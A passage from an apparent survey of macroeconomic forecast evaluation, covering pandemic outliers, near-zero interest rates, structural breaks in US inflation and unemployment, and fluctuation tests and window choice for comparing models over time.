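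Dropping the 2020 outcomes also leaves in some errors caused by that year's extreme data. A no-change forecast of unemployment made in April 2020 was 8.7 points too high a year later, and its outcome falls in 2021. To exclude such errors, a study would also have to drop the forecasts that started from extreme data.

Many studies report results with and without the extreme quarters. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), for example, repeats its results for unemployment, inflation and the interest rate on a window that ends in December 2019. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) instead plots running totals of squared errors and log scores separately for 2020 and 2021. If the models rank the same either way, it does not matter whether those quarters are included. If the ranking changes, the study has shown which model forecast better during one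 pandemic, and readers can decide how much weight that deserves.

### Interest rates near zero

The Federal Reserve held its policy rate close to zero from December 2008 to December 2015, and again from March 2020 to March 2022. These years distort density scores even without an extreme outcome, because a model can gain a good deal just by ruling out negative rates. Suppose the rate is 0.12 percent and a model gives a normal density for next quarter centred on that value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density puts 41 percent of its probability below zero, where the federal funds rate has never been. Removing the negative part and rescaling the rest raises the log score by 0.52 in every quarter when the rate stays positive. If the forecaster instead places the negative part's probability at a rate of exactly zero, the CRPS at an unchanged rate falls from 0.117 to 0.083.

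The log score also favors very narrow densities when the interest rate is pinned. If the rate stays at 0.12 percent, a density with a standard deviation of 0.05 beats one with 0.5 by 2.3 log points every quarter, and a standard deviation of 0.005 would gain another 2.3. Over the 28 quarters from 2009 to 2015, the first gap adds up to 64 log points, more than most models gain on inflation or unemployment in decades. The interest rate alone could therefore determine the ranking in a joint score for all three variables. But in the second quarter of 2022 the average rate rose from 0.12 to 0.77 percent, and the density with a standard deviation of 0.05 would have lost 81 log points to the wider one, about as much as it gains in 35 quarters without change. The CRPS limits both the gains and the losses. In a quarter without change, the same density leads by only 0.11 points.

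Many studies avoid the problem through their choice of sample period or variables. D'Agostino and colleagues stop in 2007, Clark's last forecast origin is in the third quarter of 2008, and Lenza and Primiceri leave interest rates out of their VAR. Studies that score the rate in the near-zero years can show very large differences between models. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* uses an estimation method that allows for the model being wrong, and it compares forecasts from July 2001 to December 2019. A small VAR's one-month point error for the interest rate was half that of a large VAR, and as little as a quarter when the small VAR was estimated with the new method. For unemployment and inflation, the small models' errors were all between 0.88 and 1.05 times the large VAR's. The near-zero years make up more than a third of the period and probably explain part of the contrast, because any model that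 kept predicting movement in the rate did badly in them.

A more principled solution is a shadow rate, a hypothetical interest rate that can fall below zero. In *Forecasting with Shadow-Rate VARs* (2021), Carriero, Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens assume that the observed rate equals the shadow rate or the floor, whichever is higher. They estimate the shadow rate along with the VAR, simulate it forward, and replace every simulated value below the floor with the floor. The resulting forecast has a lump of probability exactly at the floor. It has no ordinary density there, so the standard log score does not apply, but the CRPS still does.

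Other researchers replace the policy rate in an ordinary VAR with a published shadow rate, such as the one by Cynthia Wu and Fan Dora Xia. This is simple, but if they also score the forecasts against that series, they are comparing them with another model's estimates rather than observed interest rates. A third option is to forecast a one- or two-year Treasury yield, which kept moving for longer after 2008. These yields also reflect expectations of future policy, so their forecast errors are not comparable with those for the federal funds rate or the three-month bill.

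## Structural breaks in the three series, including the early 1990s

The near-zero years disrupted density scores because the interest rate no longer behaved as it had in the data used to estimate the models. A structural break is a lasting change of this kind in the process that generates a series. A recession or an oil shock isn't in itself a break, because an unchanged process can produce it and the series then returns to its old behaviour.

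### Four kinds of change

A simple equation from Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, shows three of the things that can change:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \rho_t\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \text{ with standard deviation } \sigma_t.$$

The coefficient $\rho$ measures persistence, the share of a deviation from the mean that remains a quarter later. The long-run mean is $\mu/(1-\rho)$. Any of the three parameters may jump at some date. In a VAR, the coefficients that link one variable to another may jump too.

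A change in the mean increases the errors of point forecasts the most. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and the intercept $\mu$ falls from 2 to 1, so that mean inflation falls from 4 percent to 2. A forecaster who keeps the old equation will on average predict 3 percent for the next quarter and almost 4 percent for two years ahead. This bias adds 1 to the MSFE at the short horizon and almost 4 at the long one.

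A change in persistence causes forecast errors that depend on how far inflation is from its mean. If the mean stays at 2 percent but $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and inflation is now 4 percent, the old equation gives a year-ahead forecast of 2.1 percent and the correct one gives 3.3 percent. When inflation is below its mean, the error has the opposite sign, so the bias averages out over time, but the MSFE is still higher. A change in the links between variables has much the same effect. If inflation stops responding to unemployment, a VAR that still contains the old response will forecast worst when unemployment is far from normal.

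A change in the size of the shocks does not change the best point forecast, although forecast errors grow or shrink. It mainly harms density forecasts. If the standard deviation of the shocks halves and the forecaster doesn't notice, a 70 percent interval will contain 96 percent of outcomes. If it doubles, the interval will contain 40 percent. Rossi notes that much of the macroeconomic literature still assumes constant volatility.

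### How researchers date a break

If the break date is known, the researcher can estimate the equation separately before and after it and use a Chow test to check whether the two sets of coefficients differ by more than chance. If the date is unknown, the researcher can follow Richard Quandt and compute the Chow statistic for every candidate date, then keep the largest. The largest of many statistics is often high by chance, so the test needs a higher critical value. Researchers also leave out candidates near the two ends of the sample, where one side would have too few observations. The usual estimate of the break date is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

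That estimate is often wrong by a few quarters. Suppose inflation runs 5, 3, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 percent, and its true mean fell from 4 to 2 after the fourth quarter. The sum of squared residuals is 4.0 with a split there and 3.5 with a split one quarter earlier, so the least-squares date is one quarter too early because inflation happened to be low in the fourth quarter.

More generally, suppose the mean falls by $\delta$ and the noise is normal, independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the researcher knew both means, the chance that a date $k$ quarters away would fit better than the true one would be

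$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a fall of 1.5 points and noise of 1 point, this is 23 percent for a date one quarter away and 7 percent for a date a year away. Only the quarters between the two dates affect the comparison, so another thirty years of data would not help. Persistent noise makes matters worse, since one shock can keep inflation low for several quarters and look like a new mean.

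### The mid-1980s

The Great Moderation is the fall in US macroeconomic volatility that began in the mid-1980s. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, report that the standard deviation of annual GDP growth fell from 2.7 percent in 1960–1983 to 1.6 percent in 1984–2001. About 40 percent of the 168 series they tested had a break in variance between 1983 and 1985. The break date is uncertain even for GDP growth, with a 67 percent confidence interval from the end of 1982 to the third quarter of 1985. The size of shocks changed more than the mean did. McConnell and Perez-Quiros (1997), in *Output fluctuations in the United States*, date the fall in volatility to 1984 and find that average growth stayed the same.

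Inflation changed in a more particular way, which Stock and Watson describe in their 2007 paper with the trend-plus-noise model:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the trend, $\eta_t$ is noise that lasts one quarter, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock that shifts the trend for good. The variances of both kinds of shock drift over time:

$$\ln\sigma^2_{\eta,t} = \ln\sigma^2_{\eta,t-1} + \nu_{\eta,t}, \qquad \ln\sigma^2_{\varepsilon,t} = \ln\sigma^2_{\varepsilon,t-1} + \nu_{\varepsilon,t}.$$

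The forecast for every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. When the variances are constant, this estimate is the weighted average of past inflation described earlier, with weights that depend on $\theta$. The forecast moves by a fraction $1-\theta$ of each surprise. If trend shocks are small relative to noise, $\theta$ is high and the forecaster should mostly ignore a surprise.

The next table gives their estimates for GDP price inflation, which assume constant variances within each period. The last four rows break down the expected squared error of a forecast of inflation over the next four quarters.

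| | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of trend shocks | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| $\theta$ | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Fraction of a surprise that moves the forecast | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| Expected squared error | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| – from future trend shocks | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| – from misjudging the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| – from future noise | 0.11 | 0.09 |

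The noise in inflation hardly changed, but the shocks to its trend shrank by more than two-thirds. Inflation therefore became easier to forecast in absolute terms, and the RMSE of every model in the comparison fell by at least half.

Naive rules also became harder to beat. Foreseeing every trend shock over the coming year would have removed 79 percent of the expected squared error before 1984, but only 37 percent afterwards. Phillips curves use unemployment to predict such movements, so they could reduce the error by much less after 1984. Unemployment and output also varied less then, which reduced their predictive value even if their effect on inflation stayed the same. Two years ahead, a Phillips curve based on capacity utilization had an MSFE 45 percent below the autoregression's in 1970–1983 and 52 percent above it in 1984–2004. The Atkeson–Ohanian average happened to weight past inflation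 almost as the model would with $\theta$ near 0.65, which explains why it did well at horizons of a year or more.

The statistical evidence is stronger for the change in inflation than for the ranking of forecasts. The fall in the size of trend shocks has a t-statistic of −4.75, but many of the relative MSFEs are within one standard error of 1.

### The early 1990s

In Stock and Watson's model with drifting variances, the standard deviation of trend shocks was nearly 1.5 points in the 1970s and early 1980s, fell to about 0.5 in the mid-1980s, and fell by a smaller amount after 1990. By the end of their data in 2004 it was below 0.2, the lowest since 1954.

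Levin and Piger (2004), in *Is Inflation Persistence Intrinsic in Industrial Economies?*, describe the change in the same period as a drop in the mean. They fitted autoregressions to four price indexes for each of twelve countries over 1984–2003 and tested for one shift in the intercept at an unknown date, excluding dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under a model with a shift than under one without. The table shows the US results.

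| Price index | Break date | p-value | Bayes factor | Change in mean, points | Persistence, ignoring the break | Persistence, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | 1991 Q2 | 0.03 | 24.0 | −1.46 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Consumption deflator | 1991 Q1 | 0.02 | 67.5 | −1.76 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Core CPI | 1991 Q2 | 0.04 | 1.1 | −1.91 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| CPI | none | 0.11 | 4.5 | – | 0.65 | – |

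There is strong evidence of a break in the two deflators. For the CPI, the classical test finds a break in the core index but not in the total, while the Bayes factor favours a break in the total and is close to even for the core.

The last two columns show how a break in the mean can look like persistence. If inflation is above its sample average for seven years and below it for the next twelve, those long runs look like slow adjustment in an autoregression with one constant mean. When Levin and Piger allowed the mean to shift, deviations from it in the two deflators died out within a few quarters. They found no evidence that persistence itself changed in 1991, with p-values of 0.35 to 0.73.

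The opposite error is also possible, because very persistent inflation wanders, and a test may mistake the wandering for a shift in the mean. Clark (2003), in *Disaggregate Evidence on the Persistence of Consumer Price Inflation*, measured this risk by simulating series that resembled core consumption inflation but had no break. At a nominal level of 10 percent, the test falsely found a break in 56 percent of samples with the standard critical values, 45 percent with the bootstrap that Levin and Piger mainly used, and 14 percent with a simpler bootstrap that simulates the estimated autoregression. Levin and Piger report that a bootstrap of the simpler type gives almost the same results as their main one, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the 1991 breaks.

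Clark applied the more reliable bootstrap to US data for 1984–2002 and also found a fall in the mean, but slightly later. The estimated date was the first quarter of 1992 for core consumption inflation and the second quarter for eleven spending categories tested together. Of 109 detailed categories, 52 had a significant shift, at an average date of late 1993. Evidence of a change in persistence was weaker, with breaks in 30 categories. Clark chose the first quarter of 1993 as a compromise date. Allowing for this shift cut the estimated persistence of core consumption inflation from 0.91 to 0.40. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.21 to 1.05, however, so Clark could not rule out a series that never returns to a mean.

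These studies differ by up to two years about the date, which is unsurprising given how imprecise such estimates are. Their disagreement with Stock and Watson matters more, because they describe a single step down, whereas Stock and Watson describe a trend that moves less and less. Stock and Watson estimated persistence without allowing for a step, and found values consistent with a permanent trend in both of their periods. Clark points out that surveys of long-run inflation expectations fell gradually, which fits a drifting mean better than a jump. Clark's own tests for drift found none, but such tests have little power. The two accounts would have had similar consequences for a forecaster in the late 1990s, because under either one inflation stayed near a stable level and the latest figure was mostly noise. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir note that the median of the last 20 quarters is the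 best point forecast when inflation fluctuates at random around a fixed level, which may be why it did so well in their test.

As to the cause, the United States, unlike several other countries in Levin and Piger's sample, did not adopt a formal inflation target in these years. Cecchetti and Debelle (2006), in *Has the inflation process changed?*, conclude that recessions and changes in monetary policy lowered the mean of inflation with little effect on persistence, and that shifts in inflation expectations were probably the immediate cause. Conrad and Eife date the sharp fall in the persistence of US inflation around its trend to the early 1980s, a decade before the drop in the mean.

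Unemployment is another candidate for a break in the early 1990s. The recession ended in March 1991, but the unemployment rate kept rising until June 1992, when it reached 7.8 percent. To check whether this was abnormal, Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues (2016), in *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?*, estimated a VAR on data up to the third quarter of 1990 and used it to forecast the other variables given the actual path of GDP afterwards. The unemployment forecasts were fairly accurate, so slow output growth accounts for most of the slow recovery in jobs. The interest rate forecasts were much too high. This is consistent with a lower mean of inflation, since the Federal Reserve needs a lower rate when inflation is lower, but unusually loose monetary policy would have the same effect.

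### 2008 and 2020–2023

Aastveit and colleagues find much clearer evidence of a break in 2008. Their main VAR has GDP growth, unemployment, core consumption inflation and the federal funds rate, with data from 1985 to mid-2015. They treat each possible break date as a separate model, add one model without a break, and give all of them equal probability in advance. The probability of model $i$ after seeing the data is then

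$$\frac{ML_i}{\sum_j ML_j},$$

where $ML_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to the observed data. The second and third quarters of 2008 together receive 97 percent, and the model without a break receives essentially nothing. The procedure allows only one break, so it does not show that nothing happened in the early 1990s.

The main change was in the link between output and unemployment. Given the actual path of GDP, a VAR estimated up to mid-2008 predicted a much smaller rise in unemployment than occurred, and later a much slower fall. Inflation and the funds rate mostly stayed within the forecast bands, though in the lower part.

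In 2012, Stock and Watson reached a different conclusion using a factor model, in which a few common forces drive many series. They attributed the recession to very large shocks and found no change in how the economy responded to them. Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide, with a similar model, found that the responses had changed drastically. According to Aastveit and colleagues, the results differ because of the assumption a factor model needs to separate the size of a shock from the strength of the response. A series that moves twice as much may have received a shock twice as large or responded twice as strongly to the same shock. Their VAR does not need that assumption. When they estimated it on data to 2015 and allowed for a break, actual unemployment fell inside the forecast bands, which they would not expect if large shocks alone were responsible.

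The years from 2020 to 2023 are harder to classify. The jump in unemployment in April 2020 looks like a burst of enormous shocks, since Lenza and Primiceri got nearly the same coefficients with and without the pandemic months once they allowed for the size of those shocks. Consumer price inflation surged in 2021 but was back below 3 percent in 2024, so the surge was not a lasting rise in the mean. It could still reflect a temporary change in how the variables affect each other, such as prices responding more strongly to a tight labour market, or large supply shocks.

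The standard tests are of little help yet with recent breaks. A sample from 1984 through the third quarter of 2026 has 171 quarters, and a test that excludes the last 15 percent as possible break dates cannot place a break after early 2020.

### What a forecaster could have known

Rossi's plot showed that inflation forecasts from Federal Reserve staff and the professional survey were slow to adjust and stayed too high for about two decades after 1980. The mean of inflation fell in the early 1990s, in the middle of that period, so the fall can explain only part of the error.

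An average adjusts slowly to such a fall. If mean inflation dropped by 1.5 points in the second quarter of 1991, a forecast equal to the average since the start of 1984 would still have been 1.2 points too high two years later and 0.5 points too high at the end of 2003. The trend-plus-noise model adjusts faster, but with $\theta$ at 0.85, Stock and Watson's estimate for the end of their sample, its forecast would still have been 0.8 points too high after one year and 0.4 after two. A forecaster who reacted faster would have made larger errors in the other quarters by responding to noise.

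The forecaster also could not have read about the break at the time. McConnell and Perez-Quiros published their working paper on the 1984 fall in volatility in 1997, and Levin and Piger's dates for the early 1990s came out in 2004. A researcher who starts estimation in 1985 "because of the Great Moderation" and then tests forecasts for 1990 is using knowledge from 1997 or later. Aastveit and colleagues also start the estimation sample for one of their forecasting models in 1985, but their test begins in 2009, when the date was common knowledge.

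A forecaster who detects a break promptly may still gain little from it. Giacomini and Rossi report that testing for a break and then estimating a model that allows for it has not worked well in practice. The estimated break date may be wrong, and the new coefficients rest on few observations. Suppose the mean falls by 0.5 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and four quarters have passed since the break. The average of those four quarters estimates the new mean with an expected squared error of 0.25. Adding the last four quarters from before the break biases the average by 0.25 points but lowers its expected squared error to 0.19. If the mean falls by 1.5 points instead, adding the old data raises the error from 0.25 to 0.69.

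## Comparing forecasts when accuracy changes over time

A lasting change in the economy can reverse the ranking of two models, and an average over the whole evaluation window can hide the reversal. Suppose models A and B forecast inflation in each of the 152 quarters from 1970 to 2007. In the 88 quarters to the end of 1991, A's loss exceeds B's by 1.0 every time. In the 64 quarters after that, it is 0.5 lower than B's every time. The average loss differential is

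$$\frac{88 \times 1.0 - 64 \times 0.5}{152} = 0.37,$$

so B wins over the whole window, although A was better throughout the last 16 years.

The average loss difference of 0.37 is correct for 1970–2007, but someone forecasting in 2008 needs to know which of the two periods the next quarter will resemble. If $p$ is the chance that it resembles the years before 1992, A's expected loss minus B's is $1.0p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$, so A is the better choice if $p$ is below one third. Choosing B because of the average amounts to setting $p$ at 88/152, or 58 percent, the share of quarters in the window that fall before 1992. That share depends on where the window starts. If it had started in 1985, A's average loss would have been 0.04 lower than B's.

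### The loss of predictability after the mid-1980s

Published results contain reversals of this kind. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, forecast nine US series, including consumer price inflation, unemployment and two interest rates. They used revised data for 131 monthly series and re-estimated every model on the latest ten years. Their naive benchmark predicts that a series will change by its recent average change. They compared it with an autoregression, a factor model that adds a few summary measures of all 131 series to the autoregression, and a pooled forecast that averages 130 equations, which each add one other series to the autoregression. The table shows results for forecasts 12 months ahead.

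| | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 | Full period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: MSFE of naive forecast | 9.43 | 1.57 | 5.02 |
| Autoregression, relative MSFE | 0.87 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| Factor model, relative MSFE | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.60 |
| Pooled forecast, relative MSFE | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Unemployment: MSFE of naive forecast | 2.42 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| Autoregression, relative MSFE | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
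| Factor model, relative MSFE | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Pooled forecast, relative MSFE | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Over the full period, the factor model's MSFE for inflation was 40 percent lower than the naive forecast's. It was 56 percent lower in 1971–1984 but 32 percent higher in the last 18 years. The full-period ratio mostly reflects the earlier years because they contain 82 percent of the naive forecast's squared error, though only 44 percent of the months: 0.82 × 0.44 + 0.18 × 1.32 = 0.60. As in Stock and Watson's results, the factor model's MSFE fell between the two periods, from 4.1 to 2.1, but the naive forecast's fell much more. For unemployment, the factor model's lead shrank from 44 to 10 percent, and the remaining lead is not statistically significant.

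Forecasts from Federal Reserve staff and the professional survey show the same pattern. Before 1985, they were significantly more accurate than a naive forecast for output and inflation, but afterwards only for the current quarter. For the two interest rates, none of the three methods was significantly more accurate than the naive forecast, even over the full period.

The models that use many series lost the most predictive power. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico conclude that the links between series weakened more than each series' link to its own past. Measures of real activity were the best predictors of inflation before 1985, but after that no single series in their panel beat the naive forecast. They add in a later version of the paper that the loss was greatest for housing indicators. Part of the decline may come from the ten-year window, which in 1990 still included the early 1980s,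 so the coefficients may have been out of date.

Unemployment can become a weaker predictor of inflation even if the economic link between them remains. If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up inflation, and this works, inflation stays steady and unemployment no longer predicts it. Rossi mentions this argument, by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, as a reason statistical models may fail to predict the very variables that policymakers try to control.

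### Stable coefficients do not guarantee stable accuracy

Rossi argues that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. A test that finds no breaks in the coefficients therefore doesn't show that the model's accuracy is stable.

To see why they are not sufficient, suppose that

$$y_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and that a forecaster ignores $x$ and always predicts zero. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \beta^2\sigma^2_x$, where the two variances are those of the shock and the predictor. At first $\beta$ is 0 and the shock has variance 1, so the expected squared error is 1. Later $\beta$ rises to 0.5, the predictor has variance 2 and the variance of the shock falls to 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.25 × 2, which is still 1.

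The ranking of two models can also stay the same after a break. Suppose a variable's noise has variance 1, and we compare a forecast of zero with the average of the last 25 quarters. If the mean was 0.4 over those quarters and has just dropped to 0.25, the forecast of zero adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the unavoidable expected squared error. The average adds 0.15² for being out of date and 1/25 for estimation noise, which also comes to 0.0625. The average was more accurate before the break, and it would still be more accurate after any smaller drop.

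Relative accuracy can also change while the coefficient on unemployment stays constant. Suppose each point of unemployment above normal always lowers inflation by 0.5 points. If unemployment's deviations from normal have a variance of 4, a model that uses them lowers the MSFE by 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. If the variance falls to 0.4, the gain falls to 0.1. Suppose also that estimating the extra coefficients adds 0.2 to the MSFE in both periods. The MSFE of the model with unemployment is then 0.8 lower than that of the model without it in the first period and 0.1 higher in the second, although the coefficient has no break for a test to detect.

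The exact offsets in the first two examples would be a coincidence in real data. Rossi's claim is about the coefficients in the forecasting equation, but in the last example the variability of unemployment changes instead. With an expanding estimation window, accuracy can also change as the sample grows, even if the economy stays the same.

Aastveit and colleagues found a break in 2008, but a VAR with constant coefficients estimated on data since 1985 was still hard to beat when they forecast the recovery from mid-2009 to early 2015.

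### Finding a reversal in the record

The simplest tool is a plot of the cumulative loss differential, the running total of A's loss minus B's. The line rises when B forecasts better and falls when A does. In the opening example, it climbs steadily to 88 at the end of 1991 and then falls to 56 by the end of 2007. Readers can find the total for any period by subtracting the line's height at the start from its height at the end, so they don't have to rely on the researcher's choice of dates.

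Chance can also produce long slopes in such a plot. If the two forecasts were equally accurate and the quarterly differential had a standard deviation of 2 and no correlation over time, the running total after 88 quarters would have a standard deviation of 19, so a climb to 30 would not be unusual.

The fluctuation test adds a measure of significance. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, designed it to follow what they call local performance, the relative accuracy of two forecasts around each date. It works as follows:

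1. Compute the loss differential for every quarter.
2. Choose a window length, for example 46 quarters, which is 30 percent of 152.
3. Compute the Diebold–Mariano statistic for the first 46 quarters, allowing for correlation over time.
4. Move the window forward by one quarter and repeat until it reaches the end of the record. This gives 107 statistics, each plotted at the middle of its window.
5. Compare the largest of them, ignoring the sign, with a critical value that allows for the number of attempts. At the 5 percent level it is about 3.0 for a window of 30 percent, 2.8 for one of 50 percent and 3.4 for one of 10 percent, instead of the usual 1.96.

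The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. Suppose the losses in the opening example also contain noise with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the ordinary test on all 152 quarters gives a statistic of about 2.1, which favours B. Windows entirely before 1992 give about 3.4, also favouring B, and windows entirely after 1991 give about −1.7, favouring A. The fluctuation test would therefore usually detect B's early lead and miss A's smaller, later one.

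A rejection by this test doesn't show that the ranking changed, since a constant lead of 1.0 for B would also produce one. The test also dates changes imprecisely. In the example, the statistic crosses zero in late 1993, almost two years after the reversal, because until then the window still contains enough quarters from B's good period to favor B. Short windows follow changes more closely but produce too many false alarms, so Giacomini and Rossi recommend a window of at least 20 percent of the evaluation period.

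If the researcher suspects a single sharp reversal at an unknown date, Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test is more suitable. For each candidate date outside the first and last 15 percent of the record, it computes a statistic for whether the average differentials before and after that date are jointly different from zero, then takes the largest statistic. In the example, a split at the end of 1991 gives t-statistics of 4.7 for B's early lead and −2.0 for A's late lead, whose squares add up to 26. A value of 6.0 would be enough to reject at the 5 percent level if the date were fixed in advance, but searching over dates raises that threshold. Most of the 26 comes from B's early lead, so this test also provides little evidence on whether A's later lead is real.

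Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, use standard break tests to check whether the mean of the loss differential has changed. In the example, the mean changes by 1.5 at the end of 1991, with a standard error of 0.33. The squared t-statistic is 21, and the critical value for an unknown break date is just under 9. Martins and Perron also found that Giacomini and Rossi's two tests can have low power when the tests allow for correlation over time, and that power need not increase with the size of the difference. A reversal makes the loss differential look correlated over time, because it is high for years and then low for years. In the example, including the 11 covariances that a 12-quarter horizon requires would raise the estimated long-run variance from about 4.5 to 15 and cut the full-sample statistic from 2.1 to 1.2, although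 the noise is uncorrelated.

All these tests also use one variance for the whole sample, so for inflation they overstate differences in accuracy from the volatile years before the mid-1980s and understate later ones.

### Dates chosen after seeing the results

The usual 1.96 threshold for a Diebold–Mariano test is right only if the researcher chose the subsample without looking at the forecasts. In the example, an ordinary test on the 64 quarters from the start of 1992 gives a statistic of −2.0, but the threshold does not apply if the researcher chose that starting date after seeing the cumulative plot turn at the end of 1991. If two forecasts are equally accurate and the researcher can start the final subsample at any quarter that leaves at least 40 quarters, at least one starting date will give a statistic beyond ±1.96 in about one record out of five.

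*Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018) illustrates the related problem of choosing where to split the data between estimation and evaluation. It computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic at every possible split to compare two models of IBM's stock volatility.

Dates for splitting the results are safer when they come from outside the forecasting exercise. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico split their results at 1985 because other researchers had already dated the fall in volatility to about that year. A split in the early 1990s, when mean inflation fell, has similar support.

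### The fluctuation test in use

Rossi applies a version of the test to the forecasts of Federal Reserve staff and the professional survey, whose inflation forecasts had been too low for years and then too high for years. The standard check regresses the forecast errors on a constant and the forecast. If the forecaster makes no predictable mistakes, both coefficients are zero. Over the whole record the p-values are 0.81 and 0.80, so there is no sign of a problem. When Rossi repeats the check in rolling windows, the largest statistic is above the 5 percent critical value for both sets of forecasts, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel within a window.

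In a 2014 review, Giacomini and Rossi plot the relative accuracy of the Federal Reserve's and the survey's inflation forecasts over time. The Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but the survey's caught up in the 1990s and 2000s and were at times more accurate. Giacomini and Rossi also reproduce a comparison by Refet Gürkaynak and colleagues, in which a structural model, built from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions, forecast inflation better than a VAR in the early part of the sample and worse in the last part.

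*Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series* (Dijk and Cho, 2026) applies the test to one-month-ahead forecasts of 108 monthly US series, using data from 1960 to late 2023 and ten-year estimation windows. It compares a large VAR with the same model estimated after capping extreme observations to keep a single extreme month from distorting the coefficients. The loss is the absolute error, and each test window covers 30 percent of the evaluation period, or about 16 years.

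In the test, capped forecasts are significantly more accurate for 54 of the 108 series and uncapped forecasts for 3, with no significant difference for the remaining 51. At the 5 percent level, chance would produce about five significant results, split between the two directions, so it could explain the 3 but would rarely produce anything close to 54.

The time paths show that capping improved forecasts of the federal funds rate and the three-month Treasury bill early in the record, which includes the very high rates of the early 1980s. For unemployment, the gains were linked to the pandemic. Dijk and Cho note that the gains are largest when the turbulent months are in the estimation data, rather than during the crisis. That makes sense, since capping protects the coefficients from past extremes but does not help predict new ones. With 16-year test windows, though, a few months around April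 2020 can dominate every window that contains them, so a significant result for unemployment may rest on one episode.

### How much old data to keep

The length of the estimation window also affects which model wins. The earlier example of averaging four quarters from each side of a break is a special case of a general formula. Suppose the mean of a series has shifted by $\delta$, its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $n$ quarters have passed since the break. If a forecaster averages those quarters and the last $k$ quarters before the break, the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

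$$\left(\frac{k\,\delta}{n+k}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+k}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. As long as $2n\delta^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, the error is lowest at

$$k^* = \frac{n\sigma^2}{2n\delta^2 - \sigma^2}.$$

For a shift of half a standard deviation, the formula gives no finite optimum in the first two quarters after the break, and the forecaster does best by keeping all the old data. Four quarters after the break, the best number of old quarters to keep is four, and after ten years it is two. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, $k^*$ is 0.24 after four quarters, which in practice means dropping the old data at once.

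In practice nobody knows $\delta$ or the date of the break. In 2007, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann compared several ways to choose a window. One uses a formula like the one above, with estimates in place of the true values. Another, cross-validation, picks the window length that would have best predicted the latest observations. A third averages forecasts from many window lengths. According to Rossi, averaging did well in their simulations, especially when the break was small and hard to detect. Later work by Pesaran and others shows that if the coefficients keep drifting by small amounts, the best weights on past observations decline exponentially with age, like those of the trend-plus-noise model for inflation.

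Another remedy, called intercept correction, keeps the window unchanged and adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In a model that predicts a constant mean, this turns the forecast into the no-change forecast. Its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2 + \delta^2$ for a forecaster who still uses the old mean. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. This is one reason no-change forecasts are hard to beat just after a large break.

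Aastveit and colleagues tested some of these choices in real time on the recovery after 2009, again with their four-variable VAR. Compared with an expanding sample from 1985, a 20-year rolling window lowered the one-quarter-ahead RMSE for output growth by 3.5 percent, but raised it by 7.5 percent for unemployment and 14 percent for inflation. Only the inflation result was significant at the 10 percent level. In the same model, averaging over windows of 8 to 30 years was consistently worse than the expanding sample for output growth. In a 13-variable VAR, the same averaging improved year-ahead forecasts of growth and inflation by more than 10 percent. The test covered only 23 quarters, which is too few to settle which window is best.

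Results can change with the estimation window, so a researcher who tries several windows and reports the best result is likely to overstate a model's accuracy. A researcher who tries only one may pick a length at which a useful model looks poor. In 2012, Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue proposed computing the test statistic for a wide range of windows and taking either the largest or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. A significant result then does not depend on one lucky choice of window, but it does not show which window to use next quarter.

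## What long-window comparisons of models with changing parameters have found

Instead of choosing an estimation window, a researcher can let a model's coefficients drift. The coefficients change a little each quarter, and older data gradually lose their influence on the latest values. The researcher must still choose a prior for how far the coefficients can move in a quarter. Several teams have tested such models on real-time data over long periods and found that how much the drift helps depends on the variable, and sometimes on the prior.

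### Three series from 1970 to 2007

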